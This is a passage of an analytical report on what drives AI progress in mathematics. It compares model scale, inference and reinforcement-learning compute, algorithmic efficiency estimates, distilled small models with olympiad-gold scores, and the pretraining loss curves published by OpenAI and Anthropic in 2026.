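Checking part of a proof helps even more. In the earlier calculation, a model that gets 95% of steps right completes a 200-step proof only about once in 28,500 attempts. If someone can divide the proof into four lemmas of 50 steps and check each one separately, each lemma takes about 13 attempts. All four take about 52 short attempts, which is as much work as 13 attempts at the whole proof. This reduces the work roughly 2,000-fold without changing the model. The calculation assumes that the right lemmas are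 known, and finding them may be the hardest part of a research problem.

Several agents can work on such parts at once. *Agents running in parallel get there faster* describes parallel agents as another way to scale AI, alongside more data, more training compute and longer reasoning. Running agents in parallel saves time, but it saves compute only if they share results or avoid repeating one another's work.

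Such a run can be very large by a user's standards and still use far less compute than training. If 1,000 agents each process 10 million tokens with a model of 1.3 trillion active parameters, the total is about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the extra computation for long texts. That is about 1/4,000 of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A laboratory could use 100 times as much compute on one conjecture, and the total would still be only about 1/40 of that training run.

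### A larger model or more attempts

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested how the value of reasoning depends on model size. They used five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models four simple tasks, including adding a list of numbers and checking whether brackets matched, and could make each task harder by lengthening the list, up to 500 items.

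The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the length n. Leaving out the small corrections at either end of the curve, it is

P(correct) ≈ exp(−n/ν)

where ν measures how long a problem the model can handle. For addition, ν was 26.4 for the smallest model and 363.5 for the largest. This is the same mathematics as a proof that fails at the first wrong step, with an accuracy per step of about 96.3% for the smallest model and 99.7% for the largest.

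ν grew as the 0.69th power of the number of parameters. Tripling a model's size, the threshold for a large increase, would therefore roughly double the length of problem it could handle. Larger models didn't reach correct answers in clearly fewer tokens, so each attempt costs more in proportion to the number of parameters.

The table uses these figures to compare one attempt by the largest model with many by the smallest, assuming that the attempts are independent and equally long and that a perfect check picks out any correct answer.

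| Numbers to add | Small model, one attempt | Large model, one attempt | Small-model attempts needed to match | Small model's compute relative to the large model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 87% | 13 | 0.3 times |
| 100 | 2.3% | 76% | 62 | 1.3 times |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% | About 1,700 | 36 times |
| 300 | 0.001% | 44% | About 50,000 | About 1,100 times |

The small model needs less compute than the larger one on short problems, but an impractical amount on long ones. A larger model is therefore most useful when a problem needs a long unbroken chain of correct steps. If someone can divide the problem and check the parts, smaller models become competitive again.

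Addition is a poor stand-in for research mathematics, because a model already knows the procedure and only has to carry it out without mistakes. The five models also differ in more than size, since they have different pretrained bases, four from Qwen and one from Llama. The break-even point would be different for proofs, but the exponential fall in reliability would favour larger models on any task where errors accumulate in the same way.

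### Whether reinforcement learning is too costly to scale

Ord argues that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to use more compute. On OpenAI's charts, 100 times the inference compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, the full rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's later training curve for o3 is roughly consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

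Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Other estimates suggest that 100 times the training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times the inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, matching that gain would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI used about 100 times more pretraining compute for each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so another improvement of that size from reinforcement learning alone would be out of reach. Ord attributes the inefficiency to how little the model learns from each attempt. In pretraining the model is corrected on every token, while in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens and learn only whether the result was right or wrong.

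The early gains nevertheless required little compute, because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training. Ord wrote in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute might bring another jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, but that further increases would then add heavily to the total compute for training. Progress after that would depend mainly on inference, which users have to pay for each time they run the model.

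Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more inference is often the cheaper choice when a model can already solve a task given enough inference. But it questions the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and the slopes rest on a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. On a comparable benchmark, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If the slope on Ord's chart doubled, the required increase would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. ScaleRL's experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's training runs, so the comparison shows how sensitive the estimate is to the slope but doesn't provide a better estimate.

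Inference also gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach the same score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by about a factor of three in those eight months. These savings come partly from better training, so part of the fall in inference cost reflects algorithmic efficiency.

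Ord's argument is strongest as a reason to doubt that adding compute to an unchanged method would extend the gains of 2024 and 2025. It applies less to a jump that comes from better training problems, more reliable checks or a better base model, because each of these can change the curve he extrapolated from.

### How much reinforcement learning adds to training compute

Total training compute is pretraining compute times (1 + r), where r is the ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute. Known and estimated values of r vary widely.

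| Case | r | Total training compute relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, Ord's rough figure | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from Khatri and colleagues | 0.0375 | 1.04 |
| o3, Ord's illustration | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4, from a chart by xAI | About 1 | About 2 |
| Ten times Grok 4's reinforcement learning | About 10 | About 11 |

Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3. By Ord's figures, total training compute rose by only about 9%. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from Grok 4's level would multiply total training compute by 5.5, which is large but below the tenfold threshold.

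A rough estimate for MAI-Thinking-1 also suggests that reinforcement learning took little compute compared with pretraining. By the usual rule, writing a solution takes about 2N operations per token and learning from it takes 6N. Microsoft used at most 12,000 solutions per training step. If they averaged 20,000 tokens and a run lasted 5,000 steps, the total would be about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5% of the model's pretraining compute. Microsoft trained three specialist models this way before combining them, so the total could be around 15%, plus the compute used for solutions it discarded.

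With pretraining unchanged, a developer starting from o3's assumed level of reinforcement learning compute would need about 100 times as much of it to raise total training compute tenfold, while one starting from Grok 4's level would need 19 times as much. Reinforcement learning could therefore produce a jump with almost no increase in total training compute when it is a small part of that total, but this becomes much harder once it uses as much compute as pretraining. Inference compute adds nothing to the total unless developers train on its output. If pretraining and reinforcement learning used equal compute in the Claude models that Anthropic trained with at most 10²⁶ total operations, each stage used at most 5 × 10²⁵.

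## Comparisons across released models

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of scale, but only in models much smaller than those that proved conjectures in 2026. Comparisons of released models cover larger systems, but the effect of scale is harder to isolate because developers change compute, data and methods together.

### Accuracy against pretraining compute

Epoch AI compared models' scores on MATH Level 5, the hardest of the MATH benchmark's five levels, with estimates of their pretraining compute. Scores rose by about 17 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, they rose by about 12 points, but only above 10²⁴ FLOP, since most models below that did no better than chance. The mathematics trend was much noisier. Recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older models with the same pretraining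 compute.

If each tenfold increase in compute adds 17 points, raising a score from 20% to 95% would take 4.4 tenfold increases, or about 26,000 times the compute. A developer starting from the 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of Meta's Llama 3 70B would need about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 400 times the estimate for Grok 4. At the usual fivefold growth a year, that would take more than six years. These figures are rough because a straight line can't hold as scores approach 100%. But OpenAI's o1-mini already scored 81% in September 2024. Epoch AI left o1 and many other top models out of the trend because it had no estimates of their compute.

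Individual models show where the noise comes from.

| Model | Released | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 45% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | February 2024 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 19% |
| Qwen2 72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 43% |
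| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |

Qwen2.5 72B scores 36 points higher on MATH than Llama 3 70B, though the two models are almost the same size and used almost the same training compute. On the trend line, a gap that wide corresponds to about 130 times the compute. The three Qwen models all have about 72 billion parameters. Their training compute rose sixfold in seven months, which corresponds to a 13-point gain on the trend line, but the score rose by 39 points. Some of the newer models' lead could come from test questions leaking into their training data, because MATH has been public since 2021.

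Models from the same generation share most of their training recipe, so comparing them gives a fairer measure of the effect of scale. Llama 3 70B used 11 times the compute of Llama 3 8B and scored 14 points higher. Llama 3.1 405B used about five times the compute of Llama 3.1 70B and scored 6 points higher. These gains come to about 13 and 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, both below 17.

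Release date probably explains part of the difference. Later models tend to use more compute and better methods, so fitting a line through models of different ages attributes some of the improvement from methods to compute. Suppose that frontier compute grows fivefold a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year. Two frontier models released 17 months apart would then differ tenfold in compute and about thirteenfold in efficiency. Together, these differences would have the same effect as a 130-fold increase in compute, but someone who looked only at compute would attribute all of it to the tenfold increase.

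Recent small models with good methods can also distort the line in the opposite direction, because they raise its low-compute end and make it flatter. The 17-point figure therefore describes the models in the sample, and a developer who retrained one of them with ten times the compute might gain much more or much less.

### Whether progress has accelerated

A change in the pace of progress can also help separate the effects of compute and method. Training compute had been growing at a fairly steady rate for years, so a sudden acceleration in ability would need some other cause.

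Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for an acceleration in four measures of ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon (the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success), a mathematics index, and WeirdML, an index of machine-learning problems. The mathematics index combined results on individual questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock version of AIME, and MathArena, a collection of competition results.

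Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, checked the curve's predictions against the next six months of data, then added another observation and repeated the test. These predictions are a better test than the fit to past data, because a flexible curve can always follow past data closely, even when it has captured no real pattern.

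Mathematics, the ECI and the time horizon all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across the three measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the tests couldn't establish a precise growth rate.

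WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused reinforcement learning on that kind of task. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. That pattern fits reinforcement learning better than a general increase in scale, which should also have helped on WeirdML.

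The timing fits less well. Epoch AI reports that the time horizon began growing about 40% faster in October 2024, a month after the first reasoning models appeared, but growth in the ECI had already sped up in April. The April date is not very reliable, though. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

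Comparing individual models gives more direct evidence than the dates do. GPT-4o scored 130 on the ECI in November 2024. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a much larger model without reasoning training, scored 137 in February 2025. By then o1 had scored 142, although it had probably used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025 with less training compute than GPT-4.5.

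Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts the gain from reasoning into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's older models and estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, and roughly ten times as much on MATH Level 5 and the mock AIME. The simple trend line gives a similar result. On MATH Level 5, o1-preview scored 68% and an earlier GPT-4o scored 49%, a gap equivalent to about 13 times the compute.

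On a logarithmic scale, about half of this gain came from training and half from longer reasoning. That split is estimated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and assumes that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. Estimates for the Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times the compute. Even so, reasoning training is the clearest case among released models of a large gain in mathematics with little extra training compute.

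Growth in the ECI did not speed up again over the following year. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, which is close to the trend of 14 points a year. Its mathematics score was higher, at 170. If GPT-5's mathematics score was also about 150, the gain was about 18 points a year, well below the 28 that would count as a fast jump. Claude models have tended to do worse in mathematics than their general scores suggest, although the difference had nearly disappeared in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Models of similar overall ability can therefore differ in mathematics because of what their developers chose to train.

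### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Reasoning training was one large improvement in method. To estimate how fast methods improve overall, Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's ability follows this formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Capability is measured on the original scale, where the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data.

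They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three Llama generations, because models in one generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. They then used this value to calculate b for every model with a compute estimate. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

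The result is sensitive to k, which is estimated from only four models in each generation. The estimated efficiency gain is 5-fold a year using the first Llama generation, 4-fold using the second, and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. Allowing for statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models at once, they got a higher value, 0.22, and an efficiency gain of only 2.7-fold a year at the frontier. They had expected this, because methods improve over time, so pooling models from different dates makes compute look more valuable than it is.

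Other estimates are both above and below sixfold. A 2024 study, also led by Anson Ho, estimated that pretraining efficiency grew about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached the same figure from the prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites both estimates and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but questions all three.

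In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed 4.5-fold. He thought pretraining loss missed much of the benefit of reinforcement learning and better data. He noted that recent gains from better methods had been much larger in mathematics and competitive programming than in some other areas, so a general estimate may be too low for mathematics.

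The highest estimates measure how quickly other models catch up with an ability that some model already has. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher took a series of ability levels and found the models that set a new record for reaching each one with the least compute. He drew a line through the records for each level. The compute needed fell sixteenfold a year on the median line and sixtyfold a year on a weighted average. He expected a twentyfold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Critics on LessWrong objected that developers tune models to benchmarks and that test questions leak, although one agreed that threefold a year was too low.

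Lines like these can be badly wrong when they are fitted to only a few models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Anson Ho wrote in February 2026, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. The difference more plausibly reflects the two companies' different methods. Ho's own guess, with reinforcement learning included, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

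### Dividing progress between compute and method

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for ln 5 / ln 30, or 47%, of that growth, and better methods account for the other 53%. Ho and colleagues' formula gives nearly the same split. Fivefold growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units of capability, and better methods add 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the observed 0.55, but this is only a weak check because they calculated b from the same capability scores.

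The split changes with the estimate of efficiency.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% |
| Greenblatt | 4.5-fold | 22.5-fold | 52% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 30-fold | 47% |
| Anson Ho in 2026 | 10-fold | 50-fold | 41% |
| Scher | 20-fold | 100-fold | 35% |

Scher's figure is useful here only as a high-end estimate, because catching up to the frontier is easier than advancing it. In the central estimates, training compute accounts for between a third and three-fifths of ordinary progress.

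A fast jump is harder to explain by compute. It means two years of ordinary progress in one, so effective compute would have to grow 900-fold (30 × 30) within a year. If efficiency improved by the usual factor of six, a developer would need 150 times the training compute. A tenfold increase in training compute, enough to count as large, would account for only about a third of the jump on a logarithmic scale, and better methods would have to improve efficiency 90-fold to account for the rest.

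Gains of that size in one year are rare, but reasoning models came fairly close. A one-off tenfold gain on top of the usual thirtyfold makes 300-fold, which is about 1.7 times the usual progress on a log scale. This calculation may count part of the gain from reasoning twice, because some of the efficiency estimates already include it.

### Whether better methods depend on scale

This accounting treats compute and method as independent, but some methods work better with more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed innovations from a small modern Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. The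 gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate effects predicted a 22-fold improvement over an older design called an LSTM, when the actual improvement was eightfold.

They then compared the two designs at different amounts of compute. Epoch AI gives the Transformer's advantage as 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain when they extended the curves to 2023 levels of compute. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from switching to Transformers and to Chinchilla's division of compute between parameters and data, two changes whose benefits grow with compute.

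If this is right, some of the progress credited to better methods depended on larger training runs, and the 47% understates the importance of compute. Gundlach and colleagues go further and suggest that growing compute, more than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain most measured algorithmic progress.

The experiments were very small, however, with models of at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the results extend the curves over about five orders of magnitude in compute. The experiments also didn't test better data or reinforcement learning.

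The choice of starting point matters even more for a jump in 2026. A Transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows with compute, but the same design offers no gain over last year's Transformer. The developers behind the 2026 results already used Transformers and knew Chinchilla's findings, so those two changes can't explain why their models improved faster than the previous generation.

Newer methods may depend on scale too. Anson Ho suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2, though it became important at GPT-4's scale. But a method that only works above a certain scale doesn't necessarily need scale to keep growing every year. Ho also observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data explained this more easily than scale did.

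### Small models with gold-medal scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for high-school students with six proof problems worth seven points each. At the 2025 contest, the gold-medal cutoff was 35 of 42 points. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model with 671 billion total parameters, had reached that score by December 2025, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Two much smaller models matched that score within months.

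| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score on the 2025 IMO problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 671 billion | 37 billion | 35 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 30 billion | 3 billion | 35 |
| SU-01, answering directly | 30 billion | 3 billion | 21 |
| SU-01, checking and revising its proofs | 30 billion | 3 billion | 35 |

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the chip company Nvidia with 3 billion active parameters. Pretraining a model of that size on 25 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1/200 of 10²⁶. Nvidia's model solved the same five problems as DeepSeek's and failed the same sixth one. One of the model's developers, a former IMO gold medallist, marked most of the proofs, and an AI model marked one that was hard for a person to check.

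Nvidia's model learned much of its mathematics from larger models. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 3.7 million solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, 676,000 from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and about 800,000 examples of writing and checking proofs, also from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They then trained it with reinforcement learning. It beat Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super on IMO AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers, by 79.3% to 77.2%. But it scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, with 79.8% against 83.7%. Training on the larger models' solutions improved its reasoning more than its knowledge.

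SU-01's training depended on two DeepSeek models. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026, *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*) fine-tuned an existing 30-billion-parameter reasoning model on 338,000 examples, most of them solutions, checks and corrections written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They then used 200 steps of reinforcement learning, in which DeepSeekMath-V2 judged whether whole proofs were valid.

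Copying from a teacher takes far less compute than training the teacher. Each example was at most 8,192 tokens long, so the whole set contained fewer than 2.8 billion tokens. Generating that many would take DeepSeek's model about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training SU-01 on them for four passes would take about the same amount. The total is about 1/250,000 of 10²⁶ FLOP, not counting reinforcement learning or the solutions that Li and colleagues discarded.

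These models are therefore strong evidence that a small model can have olympiad ability, but weak evidence that a developer could have reached that ability first with a small model. A company that wants to surpass every existing model has no stronger model to use as a teacher unless it trains one first.

SU-01 also needed extra inference compute to reach its gold-medal score. In the revision loop, the model writes a proof, looks for errors, repairs them and checks again, sometimes over more than 100,000 tokens. The loop added 14 points without any change to the model. It takes relatively little compute because the model is small. A thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each take about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, as much as a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters would use to write 230,000 tokens.

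The 2026 IMO gives cleaner evidence, because its problems couldn't have been in the training data of models that had finished training before the contest. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), the same open model, GLM 5.2, averaged 20.7 points with its developer's own agent software and 32.0 with another agent system, AutoFyn. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points from the same change, so a better way of organising the work helped the weaker model more.

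But AutoFyn did not remove the difference between models. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest with either system, while models below the frontier failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs. An open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did receive full marks on the 2026 IMO problems with a different workflow, described in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026). That system divides the work among separate sessions for solving, reviewing and verifying, and keeps what it learns from one session to the next.

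The same workflow made an even larger difference on PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems that require proofs in a formal language. When its developers called models directly, without the workflow, the models solved between zero and three problems in a 50-problem sample. With the full workflow, the system solved all 672 problems, and the proof checker Lean accepted every proof.

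## What the laboratories' loss curves show

Outsiders comparing released models have to guess how good each one was before reinforcement learning. Pretraining losses published in late 2026 partly fill that gap for OpenAI and Anthropic. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on 22 November, and Kaplan replied on 4 December with the same kind of figures for Anthropic's. Laboratories rarely share these numbers because they help competitors judge where a company stands. Both men published them as part of a debate about slowing AI development. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

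### The published figures

The tables give the main data points as 机器之心 reported them, except that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, not in September, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with their public ones, which may favour Claude.

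| OpenAI model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | Unknown |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

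| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
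| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Whether Anthropic's curve became much steeper in 2026, as 机器之心 describes it, depends on which models one counts. Loss fell by 0.029 in the 14 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, or about 0.025 a year. It fell by another 0.013 in the seven months from Mythos Preview in April to Fable 5.2 in November, or about 0.022 a year. Ending with the unreleased November model instead of Fable 5.2 gives 0.043 a year. That figure exaggerates the acceleration, because the earlier models are dated by their release, when they had already existed inside the company for some time. But these averages would not show a steep drop just before Mythos Preview.

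*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company uses its own test text and its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore doesn't show that it predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss is 0.761. The units matter because, if a token of code averages 3.5 characters, a loss of 0.9 per token is the same as a loss of 0.26 per character. The test text matters too, because some text is easier to predict and has a lower minimum loss.

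### Loss and groundbreaking mathematics

Pachocki thinks progress in pretraining is the key to understanding progress in AI, and he links particular abilities to particular levels of loss. By his account, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics when the base model reached a loss of about 0.76, the level of GPT-6.2 Astra. He expects a similar change in AI research at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes this change as a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms, possibly as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

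These differences look small when converted to perplexity. Losses of 0.904, 0.761 and 0.693 (near the middle of Pachocki's range) correspond to perplexities of 2.47, 2.14 and 2. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from 40% to 47% to 50%.

Small improvements could still matter a lot for mathematics, because success on a long proof rises steeply as errors become rarer. A better base model can also do more without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that its models can complete more tasks without a chain of thought as loss falls, according to 机器之心.

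But Pachocki's threshold for mathematics comes from one company's models. The models that reached it had also been trained with newer reinforcement learning, so the figure doesn't show that lower loss made the difference. Du and colleagues' threshold for grade-school problems has much better support, because it held for models of different sizes trained on the same text.

Choosing a threshold after the event is also easier than predicting one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The range of 0.68 to 0.70, however, is a prediction, and OpenAI will be able to test it when its models reach that range.

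### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan thinks loss reflects a model's capabilities far better than total training compute does, but he uses OpenAI's figures to show that loss doesn't capture much of the gain from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their AECI scores rise from 127 to 142.5 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scored 137, below o1 and o3. A limit on loss alone could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

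Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it will be able to do, but not the most. A good base model makes a certain level of ability likely, and reinforcement learning can then raise that level much further. Lorica also credits reinforcement learning with much of o3's improvement over GPT-4o.

OpenAI tested all four models on the same text, so the results allow a rough comparison between scale and method. GPT-4.5, which is much larger than GPT-4o, had a loss 0.028 lower and scored 10 points higher. o3's loss was only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, but it scored 22 points higher. Reasoning training therefore added about twice as many points as the larger pretraining run, and probably took far less additional compute.

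Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss to three decimal places, yet their scores rose by 10.5 points in eight months. The unreleased model from August 2026 has a loss of 0.238 and Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, yet Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher. These two models may share a pretrained model.

A few pairs of models can't show how much progress usually comes from outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for open-weight reasoning models, whose loss anyone can measure. He took 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted a linear formula:

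ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

Ivanov found that scores rise by 6.9 points a year when loss stays the same (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace (interval 35–75%) would remain if base models stopped improving.

The rest of the progress is associated with better base models, which can come from better data as well as from larger models or longer training. So larger pretraining runs explain at most about half of the improvement in this sample. The other half includes any growth in reinforcement learning compute, so it isn't all progress in methods. Some of it may also come from copying larger models, since open-weight developers often train on stronger models' outputs. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models.

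At 6.9 points a year, post-training would produce only a quarter of the 28 points that count as a fast jump. But every model in Ivanov's sample was already a reasoning model, so his estimate leaves out the initial gain from training a model to reason. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in about 11 months, from GPT-4o to o3, which shows how much a new kind of training can add when a company first uses it.

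Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also say it's unclear to what extent further progress in post-training depends on better base models. Kaplan expects developers facing a limit on pretraining to put much more reinforcement learning into smaller, cheaper base models. If either view is right, a further jump in mathematics wouldn't need a larger model.

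### The acceleration in OpenAI's loss

Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR, done with Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the acceleration as roughly four to ten times.

Pachocki's expectation for 2027 depends on this faster pace. At that pace, loss would fall from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the old rate, the same drops would take roughly three to four years.

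METR found no acceleration of similar size in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the AECI scores of OpenAI's models also suggest there was none. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by about 24 points a year while loss hardly changed. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by 27 points in 19 months, or about 17 points a year.

The gain was also smaller than expected from OpenAI's earlier models. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the gain was 10 points for each 0.028 fall in loss. At that rate, a fall of 0.141 would add 50 points. The actual gain was 27, and some of that presumably came from reinforcement learning. Reductions in loss may now improve performance less, or part of the fall may apply mainly to the code that OpenAI used for testing. A general index could also understate a gain concentrated in mathematics.

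### Repaired pretraining and unused compute

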